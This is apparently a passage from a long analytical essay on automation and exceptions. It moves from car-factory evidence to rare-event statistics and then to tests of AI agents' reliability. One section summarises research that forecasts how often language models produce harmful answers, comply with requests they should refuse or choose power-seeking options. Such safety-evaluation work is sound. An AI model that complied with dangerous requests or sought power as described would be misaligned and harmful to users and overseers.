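Automation succeeded in the body shop largely because engineers made the parts reaching the machines more uniform. A welding robot that repeats an exact movement needs every panel in the same place, so body shops hold the panels in rigid fixtures and measure them during production. Krzywdzinski writes that by the 2010s the measuring equipment on body lines registered hundreds or thousands of points, because a deviation of even a millimetre or so could affect the stiffness of the body and the fit of later parts. If the press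 shop delivers accurate panels, there are no bent ones at the welding robot that would need a person's judgement.

Engineers could also remove the task itself. Sealing the joints in a car body takes a lot of labour, and robots did most of it in fewer than 15% of the plants that MacDuffie and Pil surveyed. Some plants instead tightened their tolerances and redesigned the panels so that there was less to seal. Tesla's underbody castings eliminate joints on a larger scale, along with the defects those joints could have had. One casting replaced 70 glued and riveted components, according to *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work*.

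Another approach was to limit variety. American plants in the survey usually built one or two models, with a separate body line for each, so they could use machines that did only one thing. In the 1990s, Daimler and Volkswagen began restricting each body line to one family of models. Japanese companies built several models on one line, mainly by designing the cars so that the same equipment could hold and weld them. Krzywdzinski attributes this flexibility mainly to product design, rather than to sophisticated digital systems or artificial intelligence.

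Assembly has had a few similar successes. In about 2009 Daimler converted a rear-axle line from manual work supported by two robots to a system with 45 robots, and halved the number of assembly workers. It did this by separating the steps machines could do from those they couldn't, and by reorganising how parts arrived. At Volkswagen's Zwickau plant, which began building an electric car in 2019, assembly automation rose from 12% to 30%, partly because an electric drivetrain is much simpler to install than an engine and gearbox. That is a large gain for one plant, but it only brought Zwickau to the level Wolfsburg had reached in the 1990s.

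Where engineers couldn't remove the variation, some divided the job between a worker and a machine. At Toyota's Kyushu plant, a worker put each bolt in place and turned it a little way by hand, and a machine then tightened it fully. MacDuffie and Pil call this "automation assist" and explain it as a way to reduce strain on workers' wrists. It also deals with the badly threaded screws that stopped the machines in Hall 54, because a worker has already started each bolt by hand.

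All of this fits the premise that machines handle exceptions worse than routine cases, since engineers went to great trouble to keep exceptions away from them. It fits less well with the idea that exceptions must keep arriving. A company can greatly reduce exceptions inside a factory, and engineers do most of that work once, when they design the part, instead of every time a car comes down the line. However, the same changes also made routine work easier, because a rigid panel in a known position suits a robot even when nothing goes wrong. We therefore can't tell from the body shop's success how much of the benefit came from having fewer exceptions.

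An accounts department has fewer of these options. It can require every supplier to use one invoice format and quote a purchase order number, which is roughly what a tighter tolerance does for a robot, but it can't stop a supplier from splitting into two companies. How far the body shop's lesson applies to AI agents depends on how much control the user has over the agents' inputs.

### Interventions within routine jobs

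In a 2013 forecast, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automating assembly jobs in the car industry at 98%, because the tasks are so repetitive. The German sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer objects to calling these tasks "routine". According to *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work*, which draws on several of her studies, even repetitive, unskilled jobs require considerable experience and creative problem-solving. Workers in many of the jobs the forecast classed as highly routine spend a good deal of their effort on problems and improvisation.

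A description of a single task leaves out the exceptions that workers handle. Fitting a door seal is the same movement every time, and somebody who watches for ten minutes may see nothing else. Over a whole shift, the worker may also notice that a box contains the wrong seals, or push a clip back before it causes trouble two stations later. If nobody records these interventions, a planner who automates the movement will leave them out, and the problems they prevented will cause stoppages. On this account, the interventions are needed because cars are complex. A modern car contains several thousand parts, and each adds ways for the work to depart from the plan.

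The order processors in Strong and Miller's study were in a similar position, since they supplied steps and knowledge that the official procedure left out. A manager who looked only at that procedure would have underestimated their work, as planners may have underestimated that of assembly workers.

Pfeiffer's argument is probably the best support from shop-floor research for the claim about exceptions. It explains why repetitive jobs survived in the department where machines did worst, and the prediction it criticises looks less plausible now that the number of assembly workers in Germany's car industry has risen, from 113,100 in 1999 to 169,800 in 2018. But a machine may still be able to do a job that involves improvisation. Some interventions correct other workers' mistakes, which would disappear if machines replaced those workers too. Others, such as working a stiff seal into place, are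 hard cases rather than exceptions. Showing that exceptions keep assembly manual would also require evidence that the jobs machines did take over had needed fewer interventions. Manual welders must have dealt with badly fitting panels all the time, but robots replaced most of those welders.

### Factories that run unattended

Some factory work continues for hours or days without people. Most well-documented cases involve machining, in which computer-controlled tools cut metal parts to shape. *Japan's Role in a Post-Fordist Age* (1989) describes a plant belonging to Fanuc, then the world's largest robot maker, where robots worked through the night in the dark making parts for other robots. According to Assembly Magazine's *Lights-Out Automation* (2019), machining centres could already run overnight without human intervention. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase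 in MC production capacity* (2019) reports that DS3, a Japanese machine-tool factory, can run unmanned for up to 72 hours, with automatic equipment loading the workpieces and handling the cutting oil and metal chips.

Companies with similar machines have got very different results from them. In 1986 Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School compared 60 flexible manufacturing systems in Japan with 35 in the United States. Such a system is a group of computer-controlled machine tools, linked by automatic transport, that can switch between parts. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money* reports that the average Japanese system made 93 different parts and the average American one 10. The Japanese systems ran at 84% of capacity and the American ones at 52%. The Japanese companies had needed about 6,000 hours of work to get started, compared with 25,000 for the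 American companies, according to the National Academies' *People and Technology in the Workplace* (1991).

Jaikumar blamed American managers, who in his view ran flexible machines as if they were mass-production lines. He contrasted them with a Seiko plant that could make 3,000 different watches and switch between models in about 15 seconds. Its 40 workers were engineers who spent their time introducing new products instead of tending the machines. If he was right, how much attention a machine needs depends heavily on how well people have prepared it, and Seiko's machines needed little despite the variety of watches they made.

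A larger database supports only part of this. Tchijov (1989), in *FMS in Use*, analysed 799 systems from 26 countries, including 167 in Japan and 137 in the United States. The average number of product variants per system was nearly the same in all the main Western user countries, between 172 and 182, so Jaikumar's ninefold gap in variety may reflect which plants he studied or how he counted parts. But the Japanese systems did save more labour, cutting staff by a factor of 6, compared with 4.7 in the United States and about 2.3 to 2.5 in Britain and West Germany. Tchijov also noticed that the main Japanese producers were going back to simpler systems, usually with three or four machining centres and less elaborate tool and part delivery.

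That preference for small, simple systems makes sense if nobody is there at night to deal with a stoppage. In a made-up example, a shop has 20 machines, each with a one-in-ten chance of stopping at some point during the night, and any machine that stops has to wait until morning. Suppose stoppages arrive at a constant rate, with *s* of them expected per night. The average share of the night that passes before the first one is then

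(1 − exp(−*s*)) / *s*.

For a single machine, *s* is about 0.105, so it runs for 95% of the night on average. If all 20 machines work independently, the shop loses only 5% of its output. If the same machines, with the same reliability and the same poor exception handling, form a single line in which any stop halts everything, *s* is about 2.1 and the line runs for only 42% of the night.

Final assembly is much closer to the single line. Werner Geiger, a consultant quoted in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*, says that when a fully automated station fails, large parts of the line are at risk. Finding the cause can also take a long time. A National Academies report on manufacturing notes that engineers can seldom predict how an integrated plant will fail when something in it breaks down, and that the causes are often hidden. This is one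 of the few passages in the factory literature that treat unforeseen trouble as a general problem, although it is more about the effects of broken parts than about unusual cases.

Unattended machining is evidence against the strong claim that exceptions force companies to have somebody present all the time. It doesn't show full autonomy, because people prepare the work before the night or long weekend and clear up afterwards. Assembly Magazine's strict definition of "lights out" is that no human hand touches the product, which still allows for a technician on call at home. None of these descriptions includes a count of how often the machines stopped or how often anyone had to come in.

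Claims about whole "dark factories" are harder to check. Nieves (2026), in *The 'Dark Factory' Myth*, argues that even the most automated car plants need people to install flexible parts, respond to unexpected defects and adjust processes when a new model is launched. Nieves runs a robotics company and offers no records from any plant, so this is informed opinion. Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that even the world's most advanced factories are not fully automated, and that people still do most cabin assembly and fit the wiring. Yet Gartner expects at least one carmaker to have a fully automated assembly line before 2030. If one opens, records of how often people are called in to deal with problems will be more useful evidence than footage of the robots working.

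### Robots introduced in 2025 and 2026

The newest machines have not yet changed the overall level of automation in final assembly much. Geiger puts it at 20–35% in Western Europe, depending on the plant and the product. BMW's new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, relies entirely on people for assembly. At its Emden plant, Volkswagen has automated one of the heaviest jobs, joining the body to the powertrain, with equipment that recognises each arriving vehicle and adjusts its grip and movements to the chassis and battery. This flexibility would have helped in Hall 54, but it is limited to a range of variants that the engineers defined beforehand.

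Geiger says that AI helps most where processes are already stable and the data are good, as in camera inspection or the analysis of screw-tightening data. BMW uses it in several plants to spot deviations and help decide whether a car continues or goes for rework. This is a form of exception handling, but it mainly covers detection. In most plants, people still find out what caused the defect and fix it.

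The public argument about the new robots at GM's Factory Zero has been about jobs. Union officials linked the robots to the loss of more than 1,000 jobs. ITIF's *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers* replies that the robots reportedly do one task, bolting on body panels, and that weak demand for electric vehicles explains the layoffs much better. ITIF is a think tank that favours automation, but the timing supports its explanation, since GM had cut the plant to one shift in January 2026 and idled production in March. Neither side says how often the robots stop or who restarts them, so we can learn almost nothing about exception handling from this case.

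### Variety and cost as rival explanations

Smaller batches can make a machine uneconomic even if it never meets an exception. Suppose a machine needs one minute per part and two hours to change over to a different part. Changeovers take up about 9% of its time in batches of 1,200, but two-thirds in batches of 60. The company may then be better off with people, even if every changeover goes to plan. This is the most common complaint in the German survey, and it became more pressing as carmakers added models. *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work* includes an index of product launches by German carmakers, counting body and engine variants, which rose from 20 to 60 a year in the 1980s to 80 to 190 a year in the 2010s.

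Variety can't be the whole explanation, though. American companies in the assembly plant survey had deliberately reduced variety, while Japanese and European plants built a much wider range. If variety were the main obstacle, American assembly lines should have had noticeably more automation. MacDuffie and Pil report regional averages for assembly of between 1.1% and 2.2%. Averages this close to zero leave little room for a difference to show, and American managers may have been cautious after GM's troubles. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that fewer models would have been enough.

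Cost is part of the explanation. Pacheco says cost pressure is the main limit on further assembly automation in Western Europe, where many plants have excess capacity and so have little reason to buy machines. New Chinese manufacturers are automating more aggressively, which suggests that established companies' circumstances matter as well as the technology. But cost depends partly on exceptions, as the wages of Hall 54's line controllers showed.

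Variety, cost and physically awkward parts can probably explain most of the plateau in assembly automation, even if unforeseen exceptions play no role. Known deviations also contribute, given the failure rates that plants reported and the 38% of German companies that wanted more reliable equipment. The wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car, is hard to automate even when there are no exceptions. Planners know every version of it in advance and it arrives on schedule, but people still install it in most plants because it is long and floppy and has to go into places that are hard to reach.

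## The mathematics of rare cases

The factory records seldom separate unforeseen exceptions from other stoppages, so we can't use them to estimate how often new kinds of exception occur. A company that keeps a list of the kinds it has met can estimate this with a method from wartime code-breaking. Similar mathematics covers how long an agent must work without a mistake before its record is good evidence of reliability, and how small risks add up over a long task. These results rest on assumptions that AI agents often break, sometimes to the agents' advantage, so they don't prove that agents will always need supervision, even if they can seem to.

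### How often something new turns up

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Suppose a company has handled *n* cases and sorted them into kinds, and *K*₁ of those kinds have come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case belongs to a kind the company has never seen is

*K*₁ / *n*.

Suppose that each of the 20 unforeseen invoices among the 10,000 was the only one of its kind, while every other kind came up at least twice. The estimate is then 20/10,000, or 0.2%. This works because an invoice drawn at random from the pile has a chance of exactly 20 in 10,000 of being unlike any of the other 9,999. The next invoice to arrive is compared with 10,000 others instead of 9,999, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

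*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) points out that the argument needs no assumption about how common the various kinds are. The argument does assume that the next invoice comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. With only 20 kinds to count, chance alone could easily make the estimate 50% too high or too low.

How quickly the 0.2% shrinks as invoices accumulate depends on how sharply frequency drops from the common kinds to the rare ones. If it drops sharply, the company soon meets nearly all the kinds that matter. In a heavy-tailed distribution, each of the rarest kinds might appear only once in a decade, but there are so many of them that together they remain a noticeable share of the work. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) describes such tails with a number α between 0 and 1. The number of kinds more common than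 a frequency *x* grows roughly like *x* to the power −α as *x* gets smaller. The share of cases that belong to unseen kinds then falls like *n* to the power α − 1, where *n* is the number of invoices seen so far. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much data reduces that share only tenfold.

The table compares three made-up accounts departments, each with an unseen share of 0.2% after its first 10,000 invoices. At 10,000 invoices a month, each department reaches a million after a little over eight years.

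| Distribution of kinds | Unseen share after 10,000 invoices | Unseen share after 1 million | New kinds per month by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light tail (each kind 5% rarer than the one before) | 0.2% | 0.002% | 0.2 |
| Heavy tail, α = 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 2 |
| Heavy tail, α = 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.08% | 8 |

A heavy tail would therefore support the premise that exceptions keep arriving, even in a business that never changed. A company can roughly gauge how heavy its own tail is by plotting the number of kinds it has met against the number of cases. With α = 0.5, the number of kinds grows tenfold between 10,000 invoices and a million, whereas with a light tail it soon grows very slowly. Good–Turing is also more dependable when the tail is heavy. According to *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), its percentage error becomes small for heavy-tailed distributions but not for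 light-tailed ones like the one in the table, and no other method works for every distribution.

In practice, the count depends on how someone sorts the cases. A clerk might treat the split supplier as a new kind of exception or as another instance of two firms billing for one delivery, and a clerk who uses broader categories will find fewer new kinds. The count also leaves out exceptions that nobody notices. If the business changes, as the order processors' firm did in Strong and Miller's study, last year's count will underestimate how much is new this year.

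The biggest gap between this estimate and the claim about agents is that an agent need not fail on a kind of case it has not seen. Unlike a conventional program, it can improvise when nobody has written a handler. If it handles nine out of ten new kinds properly, novelty causes failures in 0.02% of cases rather than 0.2%. The department with α = 0.5 would need eight years of invoices to get the same reduction from experience alone. Whether agents generalise this well has to be tested, because it cannot be derived from the formula.

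### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent handles *n* invoices and a careful checker finds no mistakes. If the agent's true failure rate were *p*, and the invoices were independent, the chance of finding no mistakes would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* invoices without a mistake, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

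To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the agent has to process about 30,000 invoices without a mistake, which takes three months. A single mistake raises the requirement to about 47,000. The checker also has to catch every mistake, which is laborious if the agent's failures produce no visible error.

An agent could earn a reputation for reliability almost entirely on routine cases, so a clean overall record is much weaker evidence of how it handles unforeseen ones. Those 30,000 invoices might include only 60 unforeseen exceptions. Even if the agent handled all 60 correctly, its failure rate on such cases could still be up to 5% under the rule. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 such cases without a failure. At 20 a month, that would take 15 months, or longer if new kinds of exceptions become scarcer.

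Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far testing can go when failure is catastrophic. Regulators of civil aircraft commonly ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

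*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of 1,000 more. To reach an even chance of a billion more, an observer would have to watch for a billion hours without a failure, or over 100,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In the testing of one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much total testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures rarely and are hard to find. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. This is much like the heavy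 tail in the invoice example, except that the rare cases come from faults in the program rather than from events in the world.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out by testing except to run the program for a long time again. The problem is larger for a company that replaces the model inside its agent, because any clean record came from running the old model. Other evidence, such as the developer's history with similar products, can add to testing, but far too little. If ten earlier products all met their targets, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own.

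*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the same sort of calculation to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, in line with the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and measuring the actual rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

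For less serious events, though, Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough, because human drivers have about 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. So the limits of testing matter most when a failure is both very rare and very serious. Most office work isn't like that. If a wrong payment costs $200 to recover, a company may accept one mistake in 1,000, which it can test for with 3,000 invoices in nine days. It can also start using the agent before it has that proof and treat the early mistakes as part of the cost of testing.

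Fraud is harder to test for. If one invoice in a million would trick the agent into paying out $2 million, the average loss is $2 per invoice. But to rule out that failure rate, the company would need to process about three million invoices without a failure, which would take 25 years at 10,000 a month. Cases are also not always independent. A change in tax law could cause thousands of similar mistakes in one day, and a fraudster who finds a weakness will use it again.

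### Forecasts from near misses

Counting only failures discards information if some clean results were closer to failure than others. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once could produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used this variation to estimate how badly a model would behave in deployment without having seen it misbehave in testing.

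For each test prompt they measured the probability *p* that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. They converted it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Results about the extremes of random samples suggest that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then

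log(1/*n*) = *a* *Q*(*n*) + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to much larger *n*.

In a made-up example, the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Extrapolating from these figures gives about 3% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 18% for the worst in 100,000. A company that tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see nothing wrong, but one of 100,000 users might get the harmful answer fairly easily.

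Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions that gave the model a chance to seek power. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution of scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but testing each of the 900 prompts once would often have given no warning.

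They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. The second condition is a serious limitation for unforeseen exceptions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts flagged as toxic, and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

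Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can forecast these failures well. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models so that common prompts became more informative about rare ones. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a password game and a simple grid world. The results are promising, but both experiments are much simpler than the work of an accounts department.

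*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to estimate how often a model produces rare outputs. Researchers sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces those outputs more often, and reweight the results to match the original. This needs fewer samples for a given prompt, but researchers still have to think of which prompts to test.

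A company could run an agent through an old exception 1,000 times in a simulation and see how often the agent paid both halves of the split supplier. The company would learn a lot about exceptions resembling those on file. The forecast could fail for an exception unlike any of them, as it did with the toxic prompts.

### Errors that add up over many steps

An agent can also fail without meeting anything unusual, because a long task gives it many chances to make an error. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing an *n*-step task is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9%, it completes 90%. To complete 99% of them, it can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

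Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps *H* at which the chance of success falls to *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible. Compounding errors can make agents look hopeless at one level of accuracy, but they are unlikely to be a permanent limit because modest progress could remove the problem.

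Sinha and colleagues then tested the assumption of constant accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in that experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first.

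Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models had to keep track of more text. When the researchers inserted mistakes into a model's record of its earlier answers, the model made more mistakes of its own. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

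The models made these errors in routine work, not in handling exceptions. They had the plan and all the information they needed, and they only had to look things up and add. The gain from reasoning shows how quickly this kind of limit can change.

How often an agent completes long tasks depends heavily on whether its errors are independent. Suppose an agent misreads the situation in one task out of ten and gets a tenth of the steps in that task wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine. Its average accuracy is 99% per step. If its errors were independent, it would complete 37% of 100-step tasks, but it completes 90% because all its errors fall in the tasks it misread. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It suggests that long tasks tend to go either fine or badly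 wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

Clustered errors fit the claim about exceptions better than evenly spread ones do, since an exception would explain why one task goes wrong while the others go well. But a task can also fail because it is hard or because of an unlucky early mistake. Telling these causes apart requires looking at what was unusual about the failed tasks.

Recovery matters just as much. If an agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, it completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Some errors don't need repair. A clumsy sentence in an email to a supplier, for example, doesn't stop the right amount from reaching the right account. Multiplying the success rates of every step assumes that all steps matter equally, which isn't true of most office work.

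### A constant risk of failure per minute

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so the research organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a person. It reports a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon isn't how long an AI can work on its own, as one of the researchers explains in a post for METR (2026).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results. Suppose that for every minute of work a person would need, the agent runs the same small risk of failing, like a radioactive atom that may decay at any moment. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. The agent then has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is

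*T*(*p*) = *T*(50%) × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

For *p* = 99% the factor is 0.0145, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes. Its 99.9% horizon would be less than a minute.

Ord found that the constant-hazard model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, compared with the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

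People did better on long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that the data mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

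Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success at length *t* is

exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*),

where *c* sets the scale and *k* the shape. With *k* = 1 the hazard is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that agents do better on very long tasks than he had thought, and worse on short ones.

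With *k* = 0.6, the 99% horizon falls to about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, or about half a minute for the ten-hour agent. But METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", and estimates of them depend mostly on the choice of curve.

The falling hazard may itself be an artifact of mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose the agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task. It then completes 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks, and nearly all the ten-hour tasks it completes are of the easier type. If the same constant hazard applied to every task, a 72% success rate at one hour would imply a rate under 4% at ten hours. Someone who saw only the overall success rates would therefore wrongly conclude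 that the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths can't show that the hazard falls within a task, however good the data. When Zhao also used repeated runs of the same tasks, the results for several leading models pointed towards a rising hazard, but only assuming that the start of a long task is as easy as the same work on its own.

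Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a complete 24-step task. Qwen3-8B got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a larger drop on a longer version of the task. Both models were small and did only arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents, but we can no longer assume that an hour of work has the same risk inside a long job as it does alone.

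METR's tasks also contain few of the things that cause exceptions in business, such as a supplier splitting in two partway through. Ord mentions that a computer could score all the tasks, and that they involved no other agents and few limits on resources. Agents still succeed less often on longer tasks, which again suggests that exceptions aren't the only reason they struggle with long work.

An agent with a short 99% horizon may still do long jobs reliably if somebody can divide them up. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a ten-hour half-life completes a one-hour piece 93% of the time. Suppose a company splits a ten-hour job into ten such pieces, checks each one and lets the agent retry a failed piece once. If the checks are perfect and the retries independent, the whole job succeeds 96% of the time instead of 50%. Zhao's experiment offers some support for this. When Qwen3-8B received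 steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task.

The retries are unlikely to be fully independent. Littlewood and Strigini observed that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, an agent that misunderstood the split supplier once may well misunderstand it again. The check also has to detect the error, which is easy for a sum but much harder when a payment matches a valid contract but went to the wrong half of the company.

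## Controlled tests of AI agents in unexpected situations

Researchers can test how an agent handles problems by running the same task many times and breaking something on purpose. This avoids a weakness of the factory records, in which hardly anyone noted why a line had stopped. In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents coped well with faults that produced an error message, and one of the newest models solved nearly all of a set of puzzles that came without instructions. Agents did worse when nothing signalled a problem, or when no automatic check could tell a good result from a bad one. This weakness is narrower than a general inability to handle exceptions, but it includes many of the cases an accounts department should worry about.

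### Repeating the same task

If an agent fails at random, trying again will often fix the problem. If something in the task makes it fail, it will probably fail again. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a score that helps to tell these apart. In their test, the agent works in customer service. It talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and a program then compares the final database with the correct one. The all-of-*k* score is the share of tasks that the agent gets right in every one of *k* attempts. If the agent has a chance *p* of succeeding at a given task, and its attempts are independent, that task contributes

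*p*^*k*

to the average.

Agents with the same 50% success rate can have very different all-of-*k* scores. An agent with an even chance on every task will succeed in all eight attempts on only 0.4% of them, while one that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others will have an all-of-8 score of 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models in 2024, completed fewer than half the tasks, and its all-of-8 score on retail tasks was below 25%.

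A later OpenAI model, GPT-5, failed mostly on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By contrast, an agent with an even chance of success on each attempt would succeed in all six of the attempts METR normally runs on only one task in 64. Retrying the tasks that GPT-5 always failed would not have helped, but a company that could recognise them beforehand could have given them to people and left many of the others to the agent.

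Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off where possible.

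They measured the consistency of results on each task as

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is now the share of attempts that succeeded. The score is 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. Consistency was low across all the models. Overall reliability, which also covered robustness to changes and the accuracy of the agents' confidence, improved moderately on the airline tasks over 24 months of releases and barely at all on GAIA. Accuracy rose much more.

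This is the best evidence that reliability trails capability, but the consistency formula can mislead. Under it, an agent that never succeeds is perfectly consistent, and an agent whose success rate rises from 20% to 80% keeps the same score of 0.36, although it fails a quarter as often. The formula may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. They compared only models, so we can't tell how consistent an airline's own staff would have been.

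Some agents seem to be much more dependable than others of similar ability. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that agents' scores on APIFlow-Bench differed by at most 7 percentage points when they had to succeed at least once in five attempts, but by up to 44 points when they had to succeed all five times. In contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found that the leading developers' models had similar reliability. The findings may differ because of the tasks or because of which agents each team tested.

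### Broken tools and reworded instructions

Rabanser and colleagues also ran the tasks with faults injected at a probability of 20%, such as failed connections, rejected logins and faulty tool calls. They divided the accuracy with faults by the accuracy without them, and most models scored near the maximum of 1. If the 20% applied to each tool call, an agent making ten calls would avoid every fault only about 11% of the time. An agent that gave up at the first fault would then have lost most of its successes, so these agents must have recovered by retrying or finding another way. The agents also coped with changes to the data format, such as renamed fields.

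Changes in wording affected the models more. The researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". The resulting loss of accuracy varied a lot between models, and the newest were usually only a little better than their predecessors. Some of the loss may have come from paraphrases that slightly changed the meaning, but customers also phrase things imprecisely.

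These results fit poorly with the claim about exceptions. Most of the agents handled failed connections well, and those are exceptions, though familiar ones. Reworded requests caused more trouble, even though they are routine. A company whose agent gets confused by ordinary paraphrases will need people to supervise it even if its tools never break.

However, most of the injected faults were easy to notice. When a tool times out, the agent gets an error message, much as a red lamp came on when a screw jammed in Hall 54. Unlike the machines there, the agents could often get past the fault without a person. But the faults did not include two valid-looking records that contradict each other, as in the invoice that needed procurement approval or the two halves of the split supplier. An agent could therefore score perfectly on fault recovery and still pay both halves.

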